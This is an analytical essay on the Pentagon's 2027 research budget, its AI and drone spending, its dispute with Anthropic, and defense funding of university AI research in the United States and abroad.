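The Pentagon's 2027 request would cut basic research to $2.14 billion, from $2.40 billion in 2026 and $2.36 billion in 2025. That is a drop of 11 percent from 2026 and 9 percent from 2025. The 2025 figure excludes $326 million in a line called "Defense-Wide Resources," which has no money in either later year. With that line included, the request is 20 percent below 2025.

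Press reports have described a far larger cut, probably because they measured something else. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026), which compares only annual funding, puts the cut at $207 million for basic research and $1.07 billion for applied research. Adding the two and calling the total basic research would overstate the cut sixfold. Other figures show steeper cuts because they cover smaller parts of the budget. The Army's basic research falls by 29 percent. The three services' combined funding for University Research Initiatives falls by 44 percent, from $274 million to $154 million, and the Navy requests nothing for its line.

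Whether a request is an increase or a cut also depends on what it is compared with. In May 2026 the Army's research chief, Chris Manning, told senators that the Army was requesting $2.77 billion for science and technology for 2027, 11 percent more than it had requested a year earlier. But Congress had provided more than $4 billion for 2026, so the request was about 30 percent less than the Army had received. The Navy requested $2.55 billion for 2026, received $3.30 billion, and then requested $2.41 billion for 2027, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026).

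Comparing one budget request with the next is a better way to judge what the Pentagon wants than comparing a request with the amount Congress provided, which also reflects what members of Congress want. A laboratory director who has to pay salaries will care more about the drop from the amount Congress provided. According to Manning's testimony, the Army's request for basic research funding was lower even than its previous request.

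The cuts are also uneven. DARPA's basic research rises from $358 million to $388 million, and the National Defense Education Program, which the R-1 also counts as basic research, rises slightly to $165 million. A Pentagon that had given up on science would probably have cut these too. In his written statement, *Reviewing Department of War Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs*, Manning (2026) warned that underinvesting in basic research would "starve the innovation pipeline of tomorrow". He also valued it as a way to see where adversaries are investing, which is the insurance motive. The Army was nevertheless willing to spend less on basic research.

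### The Army's missing AI lines

In 2026 the Army had $17.0 million for AI basic research, $13.7 million for AI applied research and $37.5 million for advanced AI technology. None of these three lines has a request for 2027.

The basic research line was never a strong sign of the Army's own plans. According to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Basic Research*, a summary by a company that tracks government spending, the work was meant to help with missions such as detecting targets and maneuvering without a driver. But the Army requested only $7.0 million for it in 2026, and Congress provided more than twice that.

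A program can also continue after its budget line disappears. DARPA's applied research line for information and communications technology had $353 million in 2025 and nothing in 2026. DARPA's total for applied research still rose by more than a third, because the agency had replaced its old lines with new ones such as "Warfighting Performance".

The R-1 doesn't show whether the Army ended its AI research or moved it. If the Army moved the basic research into its four remaining basic research lines, it did so while cutting all four. Manning's testimony suggests that at least some of the work ended. In April 2025 the Army asked him to review its science and technology program. He concluded that the Army should invest more of its own money in areas such as long-range weapons, and rely more on companies for autonomy and for command, control and communications. This evidence is indirect, since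 he did not mention the three AI lines.

The Army also requested $905 million for four new lines covering command-and-control applications, data, infrastructure and transport, all in category 6.5. Some of this replaces older programs. In Defense News' *Here’s what’s behind the US Army’s $2.1B R&D funding increase*, Representative Betty McCollum complained that cutting 41 budget lines to four would let the Army move money more easily without involving Congress. The change would also make it harder for outsiders to track a small AI project.

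The Air Force gives a clearer example of research and development funding moving in opposite directions. One of its officials told the senators that it had accepted "near-term risk" in research on AI for collaborative platforms, meaning that it was spending less on that research. Meanwhile, it requested $1.37 billion to develop Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside piloted fighters, up from $827 million. Someone who looked only at research spending would think the Air Force was losing interest in these aircraft as it prepared to build them.

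### What the drone request is worth as evidence

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's $54.6 billion request is about 25 times the Pentagon's whole request for basic research. The R-1 lists the group's request under prototypes, but much of the money would pay for production. The Overview Book describes a $53.6 billion request called "Drone Dominance", which matches the group's one-time funding. About $39.2 billion of that is for buying autonomous systems, expanding factories and developing new capabilities over several years. The other $14.4 billion is for defenses against drones.

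This plan to buy weapons is weaker evidence of intent than such plans normally are, because 98 percent of the request is one-time money that the services would receive on top of their normal budgets. They can support it without giving up a ship or an aircraft, just as the Air Force could support the Have Blue stealth project in 1976 once its leaders knew that the F-16 was safe. The $1 billion in the annual budget is more reliable evidence because it has to compete with other programs, and it is more than four times what the group received in 2026.

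The Pentagon's rules are changing too. At the May hearing, Senator Joni Ernst asked whether they were keeping pace with the group's growth. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, replied that Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, "absolutely needs updating". He said the war with Iran had shown the need for systems that find and destroy mines on their own, and described a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch. His call to update the policy suggests that the Pentagon plans to field such weapons.

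The largest AI request is harder to find in the research budget. The Overview Book gives a total of $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect commanders with weapons and sensors. Of this, $46.0 billion would build an "AI Arsenal", mainly computing infrastructure, and $6.8 billion would put existing AI into military systems and office work. AI research would receive $2.2 billion, slightly less than the Maven Smart System and a related targeting network. The $46.0 billion is one-time money, and the R-1 has only about $14 billion in one-time money apart from the drone group, the supplier program and Golden Dome, so most of the AI Arsenal must be elsewhere in the defense budget.

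### Secret programs

The R-1 gives totals for classified programs but does not describe them. They received $35.3 billion in 2025 and $37.2 billion in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $58.7 billion. That is 27 times the request for basic research, although it is a smaller share of the total than in 2025. The Air Force and Space Force account for about four-fifths of the classified request.

None of the classified money is in basic research. About 99 percent is in category 6.7, which covers upgrades to existing equipment. If that label is accurate, the classified money pays for systems much closer to use in combat than academic research is. But the services may put secret programs of every kind in 6.7 because it is convenient.

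The Navy also requests $4.6 billion for eight programs with code names such as PILOT FISH and CHALK CORAL. The R-1 lists each program's cost but not its purpose. Any of this secret money could fund AI, so the absence of a visible AI program is weak evidence that a service doesn't have one.

### How Congress responded

In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to the Pentagon's reliance on one-time money, arguing that companies need steady annual budgets before they will invest in research and factories. It also noted that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of that law's defense money. Even funding that Congress approves can therefore take a long time to become a contract.

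The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $203 billion for research and development, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary from the committee's Republican members. The Pentagon had requested $219 billion in annual money and $125 billion in one-time money. Across the defense budget, the bill would also move nearly $69 billion from the one-time request into annual funding.

The bill would add $3 billion in annual funding for the drone group's work and divide it among the services, which would control it. If this comes on top of the $1 billion the Pentagon requested, the total would be $4 billion, about 7 percent of the full request but still about 18 times the 2026 amount. Support for a large increase therefore looks real, even if Congress never passes the second reconciliation bill. In the comparison of twelve earlier projects, a user's decision to spend its own money was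 one of the better signs of later military use, though here the committee would be making that decision for the users.

A committee's bill isn't law. Both houses have to agree on a final version, and the president has to sign it.

### Buying AI from companies

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies had already built their models with private money, and the Pentagon was a customer for finished products. In the 1960s, by contrast, ARPA paid university laboratories to invent AI techniques that the armed forces might use one day. Michael estimated that American AI and cloud companies would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years. The four agreements were worth at most $800 million in total, so they could not have had much influence on what the companies chose to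 develop.

The Pentagon then spread the technology quickly. By May 2026, 1.4 million of its roughly 3 million people had used its generative AI tools, up from 80,000 before it opened a department-wide platform called GenAI.mil. This is weak evidence about weapons, since many of those people may have used the tools for routine work such as email. The Pentagon's agreements to run commercial models on its classified networks are stronger evidence. Michael said seven companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and named OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection AI.

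The Army buys some equipment the same way. When drones entered Polish and Romanian airspace in late 2025, American commanders in Europe urgently asked for a cheap defense. According to Manning, a team arrived within days to test Merops, a truck-mounted system that launches small interceptor drones and had already worked in Ukraine. The Army got 50 of them through an existing contract and later planned to buy more through its normal purchasing programs. An outsider could not have predicted that purchase from any research line in the Army's budget.

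### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk, which lets it exclude a supplier's products. At the May hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin said that all the witnesses' organizations were using Anthropic's models and were supposed to stop within two months.

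Michael gave the senators a longer list of forbidden uses, saying the contract barred the Pentagon from using the models to manage battles, develop weapons, direct interceptors or target an enemy's military infrastructure. He also worried that the company could shut the system off if it disliked how the Pentagon was using it. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a contract can contain more limits than the two Anthropic defended in public. But Michael was describing a contract with an opponent, and outsiders could not check its terms. When Senator Gary Peters asked to see them, Michael cited nondisclosure agreements and promised to seek approval.

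In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the supply-chain one, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), in The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

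### What contract terms reveal

A grant for open research normally has no clause about how the Pentagon may use the results. The professor publishes them, and anyone can then use them. A company that supplies an AI model can keep some control over it, so the company and the Pentagon have to agree on how the Pentagon may use it. Their negotiations can show which uses the Pentagon wants to keep open and what it will give up to keep them.

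The seven other companies agreed to "all lawful use cases", according to Michael. That phrase is about as uninformative as the military relevance statements of 1970. The Pentagon would want this wording if it were planning autonomous weapons, but also if it just disliked having a supplier tell it what to do.

The break with Anthropic is better evidence, because the Pentagon gave up models that its own services were using. Peters warned that it was excluding one of the world's leading AI companies. The decision suggests that the Pentagon cares a great deal about being free to use commercial AI in combat and in weapons development. On weapons development, Michael told the senators that the Pentagon needed AI companies' help with physics, aerodynamics and materials to make its defensive systems "more lethal, more accurate".

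The dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon planned either of the uses that Anthropic publicly opposed. The appeals court's majority focused on who controls the models, and a department can insist on control without having a particular use in mind. If the California court was right about retaliation, anger at the company may also explain some of the Pentagon's actions.

Outsiders will rarely get this kind of evidence. The limits Michael described had not been public before, according to Peters, and emerged only because the two sides had fallen out. When a company and the Pentagon agree on terms, neither has much reason to publish them.

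## What do today's ties between defense agencies and universities indicate?

American computer scientists depend on the Pentagon more than most academics do. In fiscal 2024 it provided 44 percent of the federal money that universities spent on computer science research, compared with 16 percent across all fields. When so many researchers have defense money, a single grant is poor evidence of a weapons plan. But the dependence gives the Pentagon power over universities, which it used in August 2026 to order 30 of them to review their foreign partnerships.

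### How much universities depend on the Pentagon

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the NSF, asks universities every year what they spent on research and development and who paid for it. The fiscal 2024 figures below come from its *Table 11. Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures at institutions*.

| Field | All federal money | Pentagon share | NSF share |
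|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace engineering | $1.58 billion | 67% | 3% |
| Electrical engineering | $3.23 billion | 60% | 18% |
| Computer and information sciences | $2.60 billion | 44% | 35% |
| Mathematics and statistics | $0.73 billion | 28% | 37% |
| Physics | $2.21 billion | 22% | 28% |
| Life sciences | $36.57 billion | 5% | 3% |
| **All fields** | $64.64 billion | 16% | 11% |

Medicine accounts for much of the gap between the Pentagon's share of federal research money in computer science and its average share across all fields. More than half of all federal research money at universities goes to the life sciences, and most of that comes from the health department. Outside the life sciences, the Pentagon's share is about 30 percent.

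These totals include applied research and development, so they don't show how much basic research the Pentagon supports. A few universities with large defense laboratories also receive much of the money. Johns Hopkins University comes first in NCSES's *Table 24*, with $1.84 billion from the Pentagon. Of that, $228 million was for computer science, a fifth of the Pentagon money that American universities spent on the subject. Much of it probably went to the university's Applied Physics Laboratory, which develops military systems. Johns Hopkins spent $292 million in federal money on computer science, according to NCSES's *Table 17*, so the Pentagon provided 78 percent of it. Without Johns Hopkins, the Pentagon's share of the field falls from 44 to 40 percent.

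Georgia Tech gets 76 percent of its federal research money from the Pentagon, according to NCSES's *Table 18*. It has a large applied laboratory that works mainly for the military. The University of Michigan receives almost as much federal research money as Georgia Tech, but only 8 percent of it comes from the Pentagon.

Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon, as Widder and colleagues note. By default, its researchers must be free to publish what they find. The university allows restricted military research in its "semi-autonomous units", and in ordinary departments by exception. It also distinguishes weapons research from other military research, but it classified Crusher, a self-driving tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university had not built any weapons onto it. An outsider would learn little from that label about what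 the Army planned to do with Crusher.

The laboratory that does the work is often a better clue to its military purpose than the university's name. The University of Texas at Austin spent $393 million of Pentagon money in fiscal 2025, nearly half of its federal research funding, according to UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026). One of its laboratories developed sonar that is aboard every Navy submarine. That work is military, but it isn't evidence of why the Navy would fund a mathematician elsewhere on campus.

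A university can also become more dependent on defense money when its other funding shrinks. Penn State (2026) reported that its research spending grew by $32.2 million in its latest fiscal year. Funding for its Applied Research Laboratory, which the Pentagon largely supports, grew by $48.2 million, so research spending elsewhere in the university must have fallen by about $16 million.

### Battlefield uses in calls for basic research

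Widder and colleagues studied what the Pentagon asks researchers to do. They downloaded 46,175 solicitations from the federal grants website, covering late 2007 to late 2023, and kept the 9,292 that came from the Pentagon. After discarding non-PDF files, they had 7,187 documents. They built a searchable database, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to find recurring programs, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. These tools helped them choose which documents to read closely.

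Several calls for basic research included military uses. The Army Research Office asked historically Black colleges for work on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and gave "field artillery targeting" as a possible use. Another call was for research on an "Internet of Battlefield Things", a network of military sensors and machines that would react faster than people can.

Like the military relevance statements of 1970, the artillery example is weak evidence of intent, because an official can nearly always think of a military use for research. The battlefield network is stronger evidence because its call also offered an "Enhanced Program", a route to applied research money. An official who arranges for applied research in advance probably hopes the basic research will lead to it, although offering the option doesn't commit the Army to anything.

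AI became steadily more prominent in the funding calls. In the late 2000s, calls from the multidisciplinary university program MURI often framed problems in terms of control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system stable. Around 2012, the emphasis shifted to big data and the study of networks. By 2024, AI appeared in the call for the Vannevar Bush fellowships under applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science.

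This is at most weak evidence of a growing plan to use AI in war, because the calls also followed academic fashion. Widder and colleagues found that new techniques appeared in the calls soon after researchers began discussing them. A sponsor that only wanted to keep up with the field would have turned to AI at about the same time, so the likelihood ratio can't be far above 1.

The change in the fellowship's neuroscience topic is harder to explain as fashion. In 2016 the goal was devices that connect brains to machines to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years it was devices that connect "warfighters" with AI systems. This suggests that somebody at the Pentagon had a new use in mind, but it doesn't show that any armed service had agreed to buy such devices.

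Widder and colleagues also describe a pattern they call "one small problem". Officials praise a technique, point out a flaw that matters in military conditions, and ask for more research. In a 2021 call, for example, officials praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. Widder and colleagues see this as a way to justify continued investment. They may be partly right, but a research office would write the same way if it simply wanted scientists to fix the flaw.

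The study covers calls rather than awards or results, so a professor who answered the lidar call might have spent the grant measuring clouds. Widder and colleagues also chose examples to interpret and did not count how many basic research calls mentioned a battlefield, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from their work. They describe their findings as indicative and say they aim less to attribute intent to officials than to show how the Pentagon and researchers shape each other's plans. A study of intent would have to compare how often calls that named a battlefield use led to development contracts with how often other calls did.

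### Two awards from the fall of 2026

The Pentagon's awards are somewhat better evidence of its intent than its calls for proposals, because by the time it makes an award it has chosen a recipient and committed money. On October 29, 2026, it announced $150 million in MURI grants to teams at 57 institutions, but they will keep receiving the money only if they make progress and funds are available.

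The Pentagon's announcement, which Newsroom America reprinted, listed earlier successes of the program, including new fuel cells, X-ray methods that help engineers design batteries, and a technique cell biologists now use to stamp tiny patterns onto surfaces. The Pentagon also said the program had contributed to military capabilities, but gave no example. Its press office may have preferred to cite peaceful results. Still, a sponsor that funds a broad range of science as insurance could expect results like these.

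In September, Prairie View A&M University, a historically Black university in Texas, announced a $9.9 million grant for a center called COMMAND-AI. The sponsor is the Army Materiel Command, which supplies the Army and maintains its equipment. According to PVAMU (2026), the center will work on AI for manufacturing, 3D printing, communications and cybersecurity until July 2031.

One of its aims is cheaper and safer *qualification*, which means proving that a material or part is good enough to use. Suppose an Army depot needs a bracket for an old truck and no company makes it anymore. The depot can print one, but it has to know it won't crack. It could print 20 and break most of them in tests. If software could learn from sensor readings during printing which brackets were likely to have hidden flaws, the depot could break fewer and install the rest sooner.

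The Prairie View center is closer to military use than a typical MURI project because its sponsor, the Army Materiel Command, could use the results in its own depots. In the comparison of twelve earlier projects, funding from the intended user was one of the better signs of later adoption. But those users were paying for a particular machine or program, while the Command gave Prairie View a grant rather than a contract to deliver a product.

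Much of the Prairie View grant is also meant to build up the university. It will support new doctoral programs in computer science and mechanical engineering, and Prairie View hopes the grant will help it join the top category of American research universities. If the Army mainly wanted better brackets, it could have hired an engineering company. The grant therefore fits the training motive at least as well as a plan to obtain a particular system. A later contract to deliver software to a depot, or a new limit on what the professors may publish, would be much stronger evidence of such a plan.

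Prairie View will receive about $2 million a year and the average MURI team $1.5 million. The two awards are too similar in size to help show strategic intent.

### Stricter conditions on the money

In August 2026 the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to review their partnerships with foreign institutions, mostly Chinese ones, and end any it would consider a problem. Universities that didn't comply could lose funding. The Pentagon didn't name the universities, but an unnamed official told the Associated Press that they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships*). A month earlier the Pentagon had updated its list of 130 foreign institutions that it accused of raising the risk that American research would be misappropriated. Most were Chinese, and several were Russian or Iranian.

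Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the Pentagon had implied wrongdoing without offering evidence. The council had helped develop the first version of the list, and Spreitzer said most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions. She worried that the Pentagon would hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list existed.

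Universities had only two weeks to investigate thousands of researchers, so they had reason to cancel anything doubtful. Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that institutions had cut foreign research ties by October to comply. Johns Hopkins would have found it especially hard to refuse, since half of its federal research money comes from the Pentagon.

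The order is good evidence that the Pentagon wants to keep American research from China, but weak evidence about any particular project, because it applies to whole universities and covers research on fungi as well as drone swarms. It also can't stop engineers in China from reading published research. Ending a partnership mainly protects what isn't published, such as early results and the practical knowledge that people pick up by working together.

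The Pentagon also plans to use AI to screen the professors it funds for ties to rival countries. Its inspector general had found that a staff of two was too small to oversee the vetting of 27,000 research awards, according to Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*. If the two split the awards and checked each one once a year, they would have less than nine minutes per award.

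Under the rules, a paper written with a scientist in China is not enough to disqualify an American researcher, so the Pentagon has to judge each applicant's outside funding and affiliations. David Cattler, who until September 2025 ran the agency that screens people for security clearances, told Sternstein that automated tools are useful for finding patterns but that human analysts must assess context and intent.

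For example, suppose 270 of the 27,000 awards involve a serious hidden tie, and a program catches 90 percent of these, or 243, but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, or about 1,337. That leaves 1,580 awards, which a small staff could examine by hand. But if officials treated a flag as a verdict, they would punish more than five innocent people for every guilty one.

Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, a program of the first Trump administration. Prosecutors charged dozens of scientists of Chinese descent with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to Sternstein. Researchers with family or colleagues in China may decide that a defense grant isn't worth the risk. The Pentagon would then lose some of the people it most wants to train or consult, especially in AI, where many leading researchers in the United States were born in China.

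### Britain, the European Union and Japan

Other governments are also moving academic research closer to defense. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had long done some defense work alongside research on subjects such as health and the environment. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to its chair that defense and national security should be at the core of its work, and indicated that its long-term funding could depend on this change. Staff complained to the charity regulator in August, and the chief executive announced her departure in September.

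Kyle's letter is stronger evidence of a government's priorities than an artillery example in a research call, because he was prepared to put a national institute's main source of public money at risk. The institute was also closing projects on subjects such as housing and online safety, and giving up existing work is normally a credible sign of new priorities. But it had begun to narrow its research before Kyle wrote, so the closures are only partly evidence of what ministers wanted. The letter concerned a whole field of research, so it didn't reveal a plan for any particular weapon.

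The European Union funds civilian and military research separately. Horizon Europe, its main research program for 2021 to 2027, may fund only projects that focus on civil applications, while the European Defence Fund, with about €8 billion, pays for military research and development. The source of a robotics laboratory's grant therefore shows whether it proposed civilian or military work more clearly than it would in the United States, although an army can still use the results of a civilian project.

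In July 2025 the European Commission proposed letting the next Horizon program, which would run from 2028 to 2034, support dual-use projects as well as civilian ones. Supporters argue that keeping civilian and defense research separate wastes money, since two programs may pay for much the same work on drones or sensors. If the Union adopts the change, outsiders will no longer be able to infer a project's purpose from the program that funds it. They will have to read each project's terms, as they already do in the United States.

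Japan's universities largely avoided military research after the Second World War. In 2015 the defense ministry's procurement agency began offering grants for basic research with possible defense uses, and the program's budget had grown to about ¥11 billion by 2017. Researchers may publish their results, and the agency says it won't classify them. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, nevertheless objected in 2017 that agency officials would manage the projects' progress and so interfere too much in the research.

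Universities submitted 58 applications to the program in 2015, 12 in 2018, and more than 100 in 2025. The program's purpose changed little over that decade, so tighter university budgets and greater worry about China and North Korea probably explain more of the rise. The number of professors who accept defense money therefore reflects their own needs and opinions more than what the defense ministry plans to build.

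Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia write that Canada plans to increase defense-related research and development by 85 percent, with AI as a key sector. They expect academics' funding opportunities to become increasingly connected to the military.

### Who is responsible for what the research becomes?

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has refused military money for most of his career. He is a Quaker and objects to settling conflicts by violence. In an essay on his website, he explains that he wrote his doctoral thesis in the 1970s on cognitive maps, the mental pictures people use to find their way around. Afterward, the only agency interested in funding more of this work wanted cruise missiles that could find their own way to a target, so he switched to AI for medicine.

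Few researchers learn a sponsor's purpose so clearly, but Kuipers also makes an argument that applies when the purpose is vague. A young professor accepts a defense grant for research they would have done anyway. The laboratory grows, students come to depend on the money, and the sponsor's needs change. At each step, adjusting the research a little is easier than letting people go, and the professor may end up doing work they would have refused at the start.

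The case for accepting the money is that anyone can use the results of open basic research. The Pentagon's basic research office cites Vannevar Bush, who led American science during the Second World War and compared basic research to a fund that later inventions draw on. The Navy helped pay for the work on backpropagation, and doctors now use neural networks trained that way to read medical scans. If the researchers had turned the Navy down, those tools might have arrived later, and the armed forces could still have used the method once somebody else published it.

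Widder and colleagues reply that the label "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room" to think of their work as unconnected to war, even when they have described its military uses to win the grant. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia call AI researchers "implicated subjects", the scholar Michael Rothberg's term for people who contribute to or benefit from a harmful system without controlling it. They don't mean that such researchers are guilty. They argue that even a basic research grant brings universities and the military closer, makes the relationship seem normal, and helps knowledge and talent pass between them.

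Open publication is a good answer to worries about who can use the results, since a published algorithm is available to hospitals as well as armies, but it does less to address worries about how defense funding affects the people who do the research. A student who spends five years on a defense grant meets program officers, visits military laboratories and learns which problems they care about, and none of that is in the published paper. Project Hindsight found that a small group of Pentagon-funded universities had trained half of the important contributors with doctorates, which suggests that these ties matter.

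But the critics' standard is so broad that refusing military money doesn't satisfy it. In 2019 DARPA and the NSF jointly supported a program on machine learning hardware, and in its call for proposals DARPA discussed how such systems could learn from new data "in the field". So civilian money can also support research with a military purpose. A company can use a published vision algorithm for surveillance no matter who funded it. A professor who wants no part in any military use would have to stop publishing or choose subjects with few military uses.

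A single refusal also seldom prevents the research. The Pentagon chose its 20 MURI teams from 451 short proposals, so it could easily have replaced a team that withdrew. Even the Google employees who got their company out of Project Maven didn't stop the project. These examples weaken the claim that refusing will slow weapons development, unless the person has rare skills or many others refuse too. They don't defeat Kuipers's argument, which is mainly about what he is willing to do with his own life.

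Researchers could refuse military funding more easily if they had other sources of money. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia suggest civilian agencies, foundations, professional societies, ethical companies and crowdfunding. The NSF would have to more than double its spending on academic computer science to replace all of the Pentagon's money for the field. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that the NSF was more than $1 billion behind on its grants in September 2026, shortly before the end of the fiscal year.

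For researchers who can't avoid military money, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia recommend examining how their own work serves military aims and looking for ways to "sabotage" those aims through collective action. Examining the work is reasonable, but sabotage is hard to reconcile with the honest effort a professor promises under a grant. It would also give the Pentagon a good reason to vet researchers even more closely.

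They also accept that the burden isn't equal. A tenured professor can influence which grants a department seeks, while a doctoral student usually works on whatever grant pays the stipend. Sireesh Gururaja, who co-wrote the study of Pentagon solicitations with two others, was at Carnegie Mellon when it appeared. He noted in the acknowledgments that military funding partly supported his work, though not that study.
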